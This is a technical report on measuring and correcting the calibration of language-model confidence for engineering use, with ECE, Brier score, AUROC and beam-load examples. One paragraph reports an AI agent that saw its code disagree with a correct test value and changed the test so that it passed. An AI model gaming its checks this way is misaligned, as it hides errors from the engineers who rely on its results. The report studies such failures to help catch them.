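The model also did badly when the load was directly above a support. An engineer would find this the easiest case, because that support takes the whole load. In one such run, the model split the load equally between the two supports. In others, it set up the right equations but made an algebra mistake, or got the size of the force right but gave its direction as down instead of up.

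Where the model was right less than 10% of the time, repeated sampling would have signaled a problem only if the wrong answers varied between runs. If the model had repeated one mistake, the agreement between runs would have looked like confidence. Liu and colleagues reported only the share of correct runs, so their results don't show which happened.

To fix this, the researchers had the model write code for OpenSeesPy, an open-source structural analysis program, which then computed the forces instead of the model. Accuracy rose above 99% on all eight problems. But when the researchers removed a complete worked example from the prompt, accuracy on three further problems fell from almost 100% to zero, because the model's code was incomplete or in the wrong order.

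In the few remaining errors, the model described the beam incorrectly, and the program correctly solved the beam it was given. Sometimes the model added a support under the free end, or spread a load over 0 to 2 m that should have covered only 1 to 2 m.

### Comparison with a solver or a second model

If the model's code described the 6 m beam correctly, a solver would return 45 kNm and expose the error in the model's figure of 30 kNm. But if the code fixed both ends of the beam, the solver would return a maximum of 30 kNm, and a calculation would then appear to support the unsafe answer. The engineer should therefore focus on checking the supports and loads in the input rather than the arithmetic. In this case she could also spot the mistake in the output, which would show moments at the ends, where a simply supported beam has none.

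A language model can also choose the wrong method of analysis. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) describes a system in which language models set up a problem and write the code, while validated solvers compute the probability of failure. The researchers trained a small model to choose the category of method, and it was right 65% of the time, more often than a larger model without that training.

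A model can also test its own work, though the test may contain the same mistake. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026) examined 249 runs in which AI agents submitted incorrect code for finite element analysis, the standard computer method for calculating stresses in structures. In 28.5% of them, the agent's tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with its code. One model, Kimi K3, misread a material parameter in both its code and its tests, so the tests passed. In another run, it had the correct stress in its test, saw that its code gave a different value, and changed the test.

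Hamdi and colleagues then had one model write the code and another test it without seeing the source. When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% and 79.4% for the two models working alone. The models working alone had a single pass and could not run their code, so some of the gain probably comes from running and revising it. Even so, an independent tester looks like one of the better ways to catch an error that a model repeats.

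Researchers still disagree about how independent a second model is. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which one model kept repeating an error and found that a larger model from another company did the same on only 9.6% of them. Adding the second model's activations to the probe raised its ranking ability on repeated errors to between 81% and 93%.

Other results are much less encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models also tend to err in the same direction on numerical estimates, with a correlation of about 0.65 between their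 errors on robust measures. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the more accurate two models are, the more their errors coincide.

These findings conflict less than they seem. Tan and colleagues counted every question that the first model got wrong, including those the second got right. The Colombian figure covers only models that were wrong, and they had few wrong options to choose from. For an engineer, disagreement between two models is a good reason to stop and check, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the second model also gives 30 kNm, it may have made the same mistake.

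| Source of confidence | What it needs | Cost per answer | Would it flag 30 kNm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model's probabilities | One run | Probably not |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One run and a few more tokens | Probably not |
| Agreement | Text only | Ten runs for ten samples | No, it gives 90% |
| Semantic entropy | Text and a way to group meanings | Ten runs, plus the grouping | No, it gives 0.33 out of 2.30 |
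| Probe | Activations and checked answers | About one run after training | Possibly |
| Second model | Another model | At least one more run | Yes, unless it makes the same error |
| Solver | Code that describes the beam | One run and a calculation | Yes, if the supports and load are right |

A solver or a second model gives an answer to compare with the first model's, but not a probability. To turn a match into a confidence figure, an office would have to record how often matching answers proved correct.

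### Long answers

Engineers rarely ask for just one number. A reply about the beam might give the moment, the support forces, a steel section, the expected deflection and the code clause that limits it. Suppose the first four are each 98% likely to be right and the clause is 60% likely. The average is about 90%, but the chance that the whole reply is right is only 55% if the errors are independent. Neither figure shows that the clause is the claim most likely to be wrong, so each claim needs its own confidence figure.

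Farquhar and colleagues split short biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and generated three new answers to every question. A claim counted as doubtful if the new answers differed in meaning from one another or from the claim. DNV notes that such methods take a lot of computing and that nobody agrees on how finely to divide an answer.

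The division matters in engineering because claims build on each other. A model may correctly give a steel section's moment resistance as 30 kNm, and give the same figure every time, but the section is still too weak for a beam that has to resist 45 kNm.

### Chains of steps

When a model works through a task in steps, the chance of at least one mistake grows with each step. If each of ten steps has a 98% chance of being right and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. With 20 steps, it is about 67%.

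Steps in a design are seldom independent, since each one uses the results of earlier ones. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, Lin and colleagues give the probability that both succeed as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each have a 98% chance of succeeding, the chance that both succeed is 96% if they are independent and 98% if they always succeed or fail together. For ten such steps, the chance that all succeed can be anywhere from 80% to 98%, depending on how the failures overlap. Assuming independence gives 82%, which is close to the worst case as long as the 98% is accurate.

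Small overstatements of confidence in each step compound over a multi-step answer. If a model's stated confidence is 98% for each of ten independent steps, but each step has only a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is about 60%. An engineer who multiplied the stated figures would get about 82%.

Multiplying the chance that each step is right, given that all the earlier ones were, gives the exact chance that every step is right. Estimating those chances takes many completed tasks with every step marked right or wrong, and few runs will reach the later steps without an error. Treating the product as the chance of a correct result also assumes that one wrong step ruins the result, but an agent that notices a failed calculation and repeats it may still finish correctly.

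Lin and colleagues tested four models' stated confidence on tasks of up to 50 steps. The stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a simple baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task, when the most design work would depend on earlier results.

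## How calibration is measured

Calibration is a property of a group of answers, so to measure it an office has to collect many answers, check each one against a trusted source, and compare the results with the confidence figures.

Suppose an office has marked 100 answers from a model that used three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
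| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0 |

The model answered 78 of 100 questions correctly, an accuracy of 78%. It had stated 95% confidence in nine of its 22 wrong answers, whereas a calibrated model would have made about three errors at that confidence level.

### Gaps between confidence and accuracy

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point for each group of answers. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the 0.60 point lies on it and the other two lie 0.10 below it, so the model is overconfident at those two levels. The diagram shows at which confidence levels a model is miscalibrated, but a plain one doesn't show how many answers each point is based on, so a point based on few answers can look as reliable as one based on many. The 0.60 point is based on only ten answers, and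 one more right answer would have moved it up to 0.70.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, and accₘ and confₘ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. For the 100 answers, this gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09, so confidence differs from accuracy by nine percentage points on average.

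ECE ignores the direction of each gap. The signed gap keeps it:

G = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)

where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (The benchmark by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, reports this figure too.) It equals mean confidence minus accuracy, or 0.87 − 0.78 = +0.09, and the plus sign means overconfidence. It matches the ECE only because no group was underconfident. If some groups are overconfident and others underconfident, their gaps cancel and G can be zero for a badly calibrated model.

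An ECE that pools different situations can also conceal errors that cancel out, as it did with the late overconfidence that Lin and colleagues found. Their agent's ECE was 0.125 over all the steps of 300 question-answering tasks, but the signed gap rose steadily from −0.166 at the first step to +0.320 at the sixth. When the researchers applied one correction to all the confidence figures, the overall ECE fell to 0.028, but the gaps at the late steps hardly changed. The agent used a model from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current models, but the same cancellation could happen with any model.

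### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. A right answer at 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. For the 100 answers, the sum is 17.25 and the score is 0.1725. The nine errors made at 0.95 account for almost half of the sum.

The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true confidence. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, stating 80% gives a lower expected score than any other figure.

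The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts in 1973:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is Σ (nₘ / N) × (confₘ − accₘ)², the penalty for miscalibration. Here it is 0.0090.
- Resolution is Σ (nₘ / N) × (accₘ − acc)², where acc is the overall accuracy. It rewards a model for sorting its answers into groups that really do differ in accuracy. Here it is 0.0081.
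- Uncertainty is acc × (1 − acc), which depends only on the share of right answers. Here it is 0.1716.

The sum is 0.0090 − 0.0081 + 0.1716 = 0.1725. The uncertainty term is about twenty times as large as either of the others, so the total mostly reflects how often the model was right. Comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions is therefore risky. A model that is right 95% of the time and assigns 95% confidence to every answer scores 0.0475, much better than 0.1725, even though its confidence is no help in identifying which answers are more likely to be wrong.

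### AUROC

The measure of ranking ability described earlier is usually called AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has higher confidence, with ties counted as half.

The example has 78 × 22 = 1,716 such pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 747 of them and equal confidence in 672. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (747 + 336) / 1,716, or about 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. The figure is also imprecise because there are only 22 errors, with a rough 95% range of 0.51 to 0.76.

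AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures. If the model had given 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997 instead of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, its AUROC would still be 0.63, but its ECE would rise from 0.09 to 0.22. For this reason, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment than calibration. That seems wrong for an office that can check only some of its answers, since it would use the order to choose which ones to check. But AUROC averages over all the answers, so an office that plans to accept only the most confident ones also needs the error rate at each possible cut-off.

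### Perfect calibration with no warning of errors

Suppose another system answers the same 100 questions, gets the same 78 right, and gives 0.78 confidence every time. All its answers fall into one group, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.78, so its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence.

The model that always states its overall accuracy can't flag a single error, yet its Brier score of 0.1716 is slightly better than the 0.1725 of the model with three confidence levels. The three-level model loses more through miscalibration (0.0090) than it gains by separating more reliable answers from less reliable ones (0.0081). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense present the Brier score as free of a flaw in ECE, which anyone can push towards zero by always stating the overall accuracy, but in this example the Brier score also favours that strategy.

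If the office had time to check 40 answers properly, it would find 13 of the 22 errors by checking the three-level model's lowest-confidence answers, but only about nine by checking a random selection of the constant system's answers.

| Confidence given to the same 100 answers | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors found by checking 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.80 or 0.60 | +0.09 | 0.09 | 0.1725 | 0.63 | 13 |
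| Always 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0.1716 | 0.50 | About 9 |
| 0.85, 0.70 or 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.1635 | 0.63 | 13 |

The last row replaces each of the three-level model's figures with the accuracy of its group. This removes the calibration error and gives the best Brier score in the table, but it doesn't change the ranking or the number of errors found. Nobody would know these exact corrections before marking the answers, so the gain on new questions would be smaller.

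Lin and colleagues' step-count baseline behaved much like the constant system. Its ECE was 0.046, against 0.125 for the agent's stated confidence, but its AUROC was 0.56, barely above chance and slightly below the agent's 0.59. Neither difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Someone who saw only the ECE figures would have chosen the step count over the agent's stated confidence. The researchers recommend reporting a calibration gap, a proper score and a ranking measure together.

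### How bins change the result

The three-level model sorts its own answers into groups. Token probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so evaluators have to divide them into bins before calculating expected calibration error (ECE), and the choice of bins can determine the result.

Suppose a model gives 0.98 confidence to 50 answers, of which 44 are right, and 0.82 to another 50, of which 46 are right. With bins 0.1 wide, the two groups fall into separate bins. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are +0.10 and −0.10, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. With bins 0.2 wide, all 100 answers share one bin. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is zero, even though the model was wrong more often when it was more confident.

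Narrow bins cause a different problem because they contain few answers. If 20 answers each have a 90% chance of being right, 18 right answers is the most likely result, but it happens less than a third of the time. The average gap between 0.90 and the observed accuracy is about 0.05, even though the confidence is exactly correct. ECE counts every such gap as error, in either direction. *V-ECE* (2026) makes the same criticism, describing binned ECE as positive even for a perfectly calibrated model.

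The effect is large in small tests. A perfectly calibrated model with the same confidence figures as the three-level model would have an average ECE of about 0.04 on 100 answers, so the office should compare its 0.09 with 0.04 rather than with zero. Any acceptance limit should also allow for this effect, because a perfectly calibrated model would usually fail an ECE limit of 0.03 on a test this small.

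In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured the bias in estimates of calibration error by simulating models whose true error they knew. The usual method, which uses 15 bins of equal width, was least accurate for perfectly calibrated models. Bins containing equal numbers of answers gave more accurate estimates. They also proposed starting with two bins and adding more as long as the model's accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They then used this method and the usual one to choose between ways of correcting the confidence of ten image classifiers. Their method led to the best correction for seven of the ten, and the usual method did so for three.

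Stated confidence clusters on round numbers, so equal-sized bins may be impossible. For example, 60 answers that all have 0.95 confidence can't sensibly be split between bins. For such models, one bin for each stated number is reasonable if the office publishes the number of answers in each bin. For continuous scores, a few well-filled bins are safer than many sparse ones. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a squared version of ECE, that the bias becomes negligible when the number of bins is small relative to the number of answers.

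### Calibration within subgroups

The model that gave 90% confidence to every answer has an overall expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But it got 78 of 80 mechanics questions right and only 12 of 20 annex questions, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points on annexes.

Subgroup calibration, or multicalibration, requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a list fixed in advance. The groups may overlap, so one question can count under "Eurocodes", "timber" and "fire". Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, measure the worst failure as

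MC = the largest value, over all groups g and bins m, of (n_gm / N) × |acc_gm − conf_gm|

where n_gm is the number of answers that belong to group g and fall in bin m. For the annexes this gives 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. For mechanics, where the model was underconfident by 7.5 points, it gives 0.8 × 0.075, which is also 0.06. Weighting by size keeps a handful of odd answers from dominating the result, but it treats a harmless gap in a common subject as equal to a dangerous one in a rare subject. An engineer working on annexes needs the unweighted gap and the number of answers behind it.

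Searching many groups for the worst one also produces false alarms. Dai and colleagues simulated peer reviews and credit decisions with known outcome probabilities, and tested about 50 groups in each. Even the true probabilities, whose real subgroup error is zero, had a positive measured error at every sample size. An office that tests 20 subjects separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect about one false alarm from a perfectly calibrated model. It can reduce false alarms by choosing the groups before seeing the results and retesting any suspicious group on new questions.

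An office shouldn't drop small groups from its calibration results. Lin and colleagues excluded steps with fewer than 30 data points from their worst-group ECE, and the excluded steps had the largest signed gaps. The signed gap needs far fewer answers than a binned ECE, so an office can report it for small groups too. For instance, 12 right answers out of 20 give a 95% range for accuracy of roughly 36% to 81%, which is very imprecise but enough to reject a claim of 90%.

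A model can also rank answers well overall but fail to rank them within a subgroup. Suppose a model gives 97.5% confidence to all the mechanics answers and 60% to all the annex answers. It is now calibrated in both subjects, and its overall AUROC is 0.83. But within each subject every answer has the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. The confidence scores reflect only that annexes are harder than mechanics, which engineers already know, so they can't help the office choose which annex answers to check.

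### Numerical answers and intervals

Many engineering answers are estimates, such as how far a foundation will settle, and can be marked right or wrong only by setting a tolerance. A model can instead give an interval, for example 20 to 30 mm with 95% confidence. The model is calibrated if the share of its intervals that contain the true value, called the coverage, matches the stated confidence.

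Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested models' confidence intervals on FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models gave the lower and upper ends of each interval as powers of ten. Across 500 questions, intervals that should have contained the answer 99% of the time contained it about 65% of the time on average.

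GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. An engineer who requested a 99% interval to be safe would have got almost no extra protection. Some of the reference answers, such as the weight of all the ants on Earth, are rough estimates. This may explain a few of the misses, but hardly a third of them.

The models in FermiEval were small and are now old, but later models also gave intervals that were too narrow. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on population statistics such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Their 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tested twelve models on data analysis, 95% intervals contained the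 true value 39% of the time.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) reported better coverage for eleven models that could search news articles before forecasting quantities such as the year's silver shortage. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1% coverage with intervals meant to reach 90%, and newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Coverage fell as the quantities grew, with most models above 80% for values between 1 and 10 and below 65% for values above 100,000. None of these tests used engineering quantities, and their results vary too much for an engineering office to rely on a coverage figure from another field.

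Coverage has the same weakness as ECE. A model could achieve exactly 90% by giving absurdly wide intervals to nine questions in ten and impossible ones to the tenth. The Winkler interval score, which both Epstein and colleagues and Qin and Andriushchenko use, penalises width as well as misses. For an interval from l to u, a true value y and a permitted miss rate α, it is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

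The distance is zero if the interval contains y. Lower scores are better. Suppose a foundation settles by 35 mm. A 95% interval of 20 to 30 mm scores 10 + 40 × 5 = 210, while a 95% interval of 10 to 60 mm scores 50. If the foundation had settled by 25 mm, the narrow interval would have scored 10 and the wide one 50. Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms of all the values first, so that questions with huge answers don't dominate the overall score.

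An engineer should also count misses above and below the interval separately. If a load exceeds the upper end, the structure may be unsafe, whereas a load below the lower end usually just means wasted material. A model's estimates can be consistently too high or too low. In Hobor and colleagues' test on American health data, the median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. If a model underestimated loads in the same way, most of its misses would be above the interval, which is the dangerous side.

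### How many answers a test needs

Ordinary calibration metrics are least informative when confidence is very high, which is also when engineers are most likely to skip a check. Suppose a model gives 99.9% confidence to a group of answers and 99% of them are right. The gap of 0.009 barely affects the ECE, but the engineer will get ten errors in 1,000 answers instead of the one they expected.

Errors at this level are rare, so a short test may not contain any. If a model's true error rate is p and its answers are independent, the chance of no errors in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that is wrong 1% of the time gets through 100 answers without an error 37% of the time. To find the highest error rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

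(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no errors in n answers, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The bound is about 1% for 300 answers and about 0.1% for 3,000.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, so if 300 error-free answers include only 30 on timber, they support an upper bound of 10% on the error rate for timber.

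| Clean, independent answers | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A bound of 0.1% is reasonable. *Modeling Logical Interdependencies* explains that analysts in safety-critical work often treat a probability of human error above 1 in 1,000 as a sign of real difficulty.

Only answers at the confidence level being tested count towards n. If a model gives at least 99% confidence to 30% of its answers, the office needs to mark about 1,000 answers to get 300 that count, and about 10,000 to get 3,000. A single error among the answers that count raises the number needed to support a bound of 1% from 300 to about 475.

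The answers must also be independent. If 300 questions are made by rewording 30 clauses ten times each, a model that misreads a clause will probably misread it in most of the wordings. In the worst case, the 300 questions provide only as much evidence as 30, and the bound is 10%.

A finding of no errors also depends on how thoroughly the markers looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers searched for it. In an engineering test, a marker who accepts any plausible clause number will find few errors, so the bound calculated with the formula will be falsely reassuring.

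### Weighting errors by severity

None of these metrics measures how much harm an error could do. Roelofs and colleagues improved on this slightly by squaring the gaps in ECE, because they reasoned that extremely miscalibrated predictions tend to do more harm. But squaring only accounts for the size of the gap, and a modest gap in advice about floor loads can matter more than a huge one in advice about paint.

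An office can account for severity by giving each question a weight, w, that reflects how much harm a wrong answer could do. It then replaces each count of answers in the ECE formula with a sum of weights. Suppose ten of the three-level model's 60 answers at 0.95 confidence concern decisions that could injure someone. The office gives each of those ten a weight of 10 and each of the other 90 answers a weight of 1.

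If three of the ten are wrong, weighting lowers the accuracy at 0.95 from 0.85 to 0.76, and the weighted ECE is 0.17. If all ten are right and the nine errors at 0.95 are on minor matters, the weighted ECE is 0.02. The ordinary ECE is 0.09 in both cases.

The weights are chosen by judgement, and large weights make the result depend on very few answers. Here ten questions carry more than half the total weight. The office should therefore also publish the unweighted result, the number of severe errors, and the model's confidence in those answers. "Three of ten safety-critical answers were wrong at 95% confidence" is easier to act on than a weighted ECE of 0.17.

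The Brier score can use the same weights:

weighted Brier = Σ wᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ

A weighted scoring rule remains proper as long as evaluators fix each weight before seeing the answer. Wrong answers do the harm, but applying the extra weight only to them rewards a model for understating its confidence. If a wrong answer counts ten times as much as a right one, a model with a 90% chance of being right gets its best expected score by stating 47% confidence. An engineer would then think a fairly reliable answer was about as likely to be wrong as right. It's better to keep the confidence figure honest and account for the severity of an error when deciding how much confidence to require.

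## Why confidence departs from accuracy and how it can be corrected

A language model is usually better calibrated after the first stage of training than after the last, and researchers have measured this decline in several models. They have less direct evidence for causes of miscalibration that are specific to engineering, such as superseded codes.

### What pre-training rewards

In pre-training, a model predicts the next piece of text and incurs a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Suppose the training texts about a certain beam use a divisor of 8 in 70% of cases and 12 in 30%. The average penalty is lowest if the model assigns 70% to 8 and 30% to 12. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that if scaling a model's higher probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty, training can still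 reduce it that way. A well-trained model should therefore have little of this kind of miscalibration.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model (one that has only been through pre-training) must get some things wrong, even if every sentence in its training text is true. The clearest case is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the base model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. A value in a little-used national annex is probably a similar kind of fact.

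### How test scores reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong, but most tests give developers little reason to do this. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of giving the right snow load from a national annex. A right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 30 points and gives about 70 wrong loads, while a model that always declines scores zero. Guessing therefore raises the expected score however small the chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

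They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. At 75% it is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). At that threshold, a guess at the snow load with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should decline to answer.

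OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows what the usual scoring hides. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% of the time and declined 1% of the questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% of the time and declined 52%. The penalties change the comparison completely:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini, points per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions |
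|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 22 |
| 1 (threshold 50%) | −51 | −4 |
| 3 (threshold 75%) | −201 | −56 |
| 9 (threshold 90%) | −651 | −212 |

If a point were deducted for each error, even the newer model would have scored higher by declining every question, since only 22 of its 48 answers were right. However, neither model was told of any penalty, and both might have declined more often if they had been.

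Kalai and colleagues prove that the incentive exists, but they did not train models under both scoring rules to measure how much it matters. Their argument also explains only why a model answers when it should decline, not why it would state 90% confidence in a guess, because a test that counts right answers doesn't score stated confidence.

### Training on human preferences

Training on people's preferences is a more likely source of inflated confidence. Developers show people pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that people often prefer confident, fluent answers, so the second model learns to rate such answers more highly, and a plausible but made-up answer can get a higher rating than an admission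 of ignorance.

The best-known early evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning.

The pattern persists in newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and finished versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects. The finished versions were 3.7 percentage points more accurate on average, but their expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 0.06 to 0.19, and to 0.22 in the normal chat format. These ECE values cover the probabilities of all four options, so they are not comparable with an ECE for chosen answers alone.

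The researchers tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, and in every family the larger model's calibration worsened less. The ECE of the smaller Gemma 3 model rose from 0.06 to 0.42, while that of the larger Llama 3.1 model rose from 0.06 to 0.11. Calibration may worsen even less in the biggest commercial models, but outsiders can't check this without access to their base versions.

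Finishing a model involves several kinds of training, and the six-model comparison doesn't show which one harms calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023: the base model, a version also trained to imitate example answers, and a version then trained further on preferred and rejected answers. Only the version with preference training was significantly miscalibrated. They attribute this to preference training not using the −ln p penalty, a proper scoring rule that both pre-training and imitation use. The evidence is weak because it comes from one old model, but it matches what the theory predicts.

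### Confidence in a model's own answers

The chat format adds another bias. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with one of the four options filled in as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. They did this for every option, presenting the answer sometimes as the model's own earlier reply and sometimes as part of the user's message.

The models stated percentages that were 18 points higher on average when an answer appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. When they chose from phrases between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers, the difference was 27 points. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 11 and 22 points. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the total was between 198% and 315%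 when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend putting the model's answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence figure. An engineer can do this in any chatbot by opening a new conversation, describing the 6 m beam and asking how likely it is that 30 kNm is right. This improved calibration in their tests, but partly because three of the four options were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in all of them would have helped. On questions without options the gap was smaller, at 10 points for stated percentages on school maths problems. The engineer will probably get a lower figure for 30 kNm, but might also get a lower one for a correct answer.

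An AI agent working through a long task keeps returning to its own earlier work, so its bias towards its own answers might build up. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten models up to 500 software repair tasks and asked them after every step how likely they were to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The experiment didn't test why, so attributing the rise in overconfidence to this bias is a guess.

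Arguing with a model can also make its confidence less reliable. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, factual questions and then pressed it to change its answers. They computed its confidence from token probabilities. The ECE was 10 to 20 percentage points higher for the second reply than for the first, depending on the question set. In 24% of the cases where confidence rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. If an engineer challenges a correct answer of 45 kNm and the model confidently replies 30 kNm, its confidence is poor evidence that the new figure is better.

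### Hard questions and easy questions

A model can also be miscalibrated because its confidence doesn't respond enough to the difficulty of the question. Michael and colleagues, whose study of eleven models was preregistered, built a test in which they could change the difficulty and little else. Each question gave a person's sex and the age they had already reached. The model guessed the age at death and stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers then worked out the true probability from American life tables. (They had planned to score each guess as a simple hit or miss, and disclosed the change.)

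For guesses that had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points from the hardest questions to the easiest, while stated confidence rose by only 46. Confidence that varies too little with difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation, and human judgements show the same pattern.

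The five models that reasoned at length before answering were much better calibrated. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94, against 0.48 for the six chat models, and their average ECE was 0.04, against 0.15. This suggests that the problem is smaller in today's leading models, most of which reason before they answer. But Barkan and colleagues found no such advantage for reasoning models on software tasks. The life-expectancy questions also made their difficulty obvious, because guessing within one year is clearly harder than guessing within 20, whereas the wording of an engineering question may not show how hard it is.

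### Superseded codes, local rules and unusual projects

A new edition of a design code might change a load that engineers have used for fifteen years. If 95 documents in the training text give the old value for every five that give the new one, a model that matches its training text will give the old value about 95% of the time. The documents with the old value may all have been correct when written. The model's probabilities would be well calibrated to the text but badly overconfident about the code now in force. This is an inference from how pre-training works, which none of the experiments above tested.

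Local rules probably cause trouble because few documents discuss them. Kalai and colleagues' result about facts that appear only once suggests that a model will often get such rules wrong. Most of the models Qiu and colleagues tested also did better when the question named the Hong Kong code. But both results concern errors, and the models would be overconfident only if their confidence failed to drop along with their accuracy. The life-expectancy results make that plausible, but they come from a very different kind of question.

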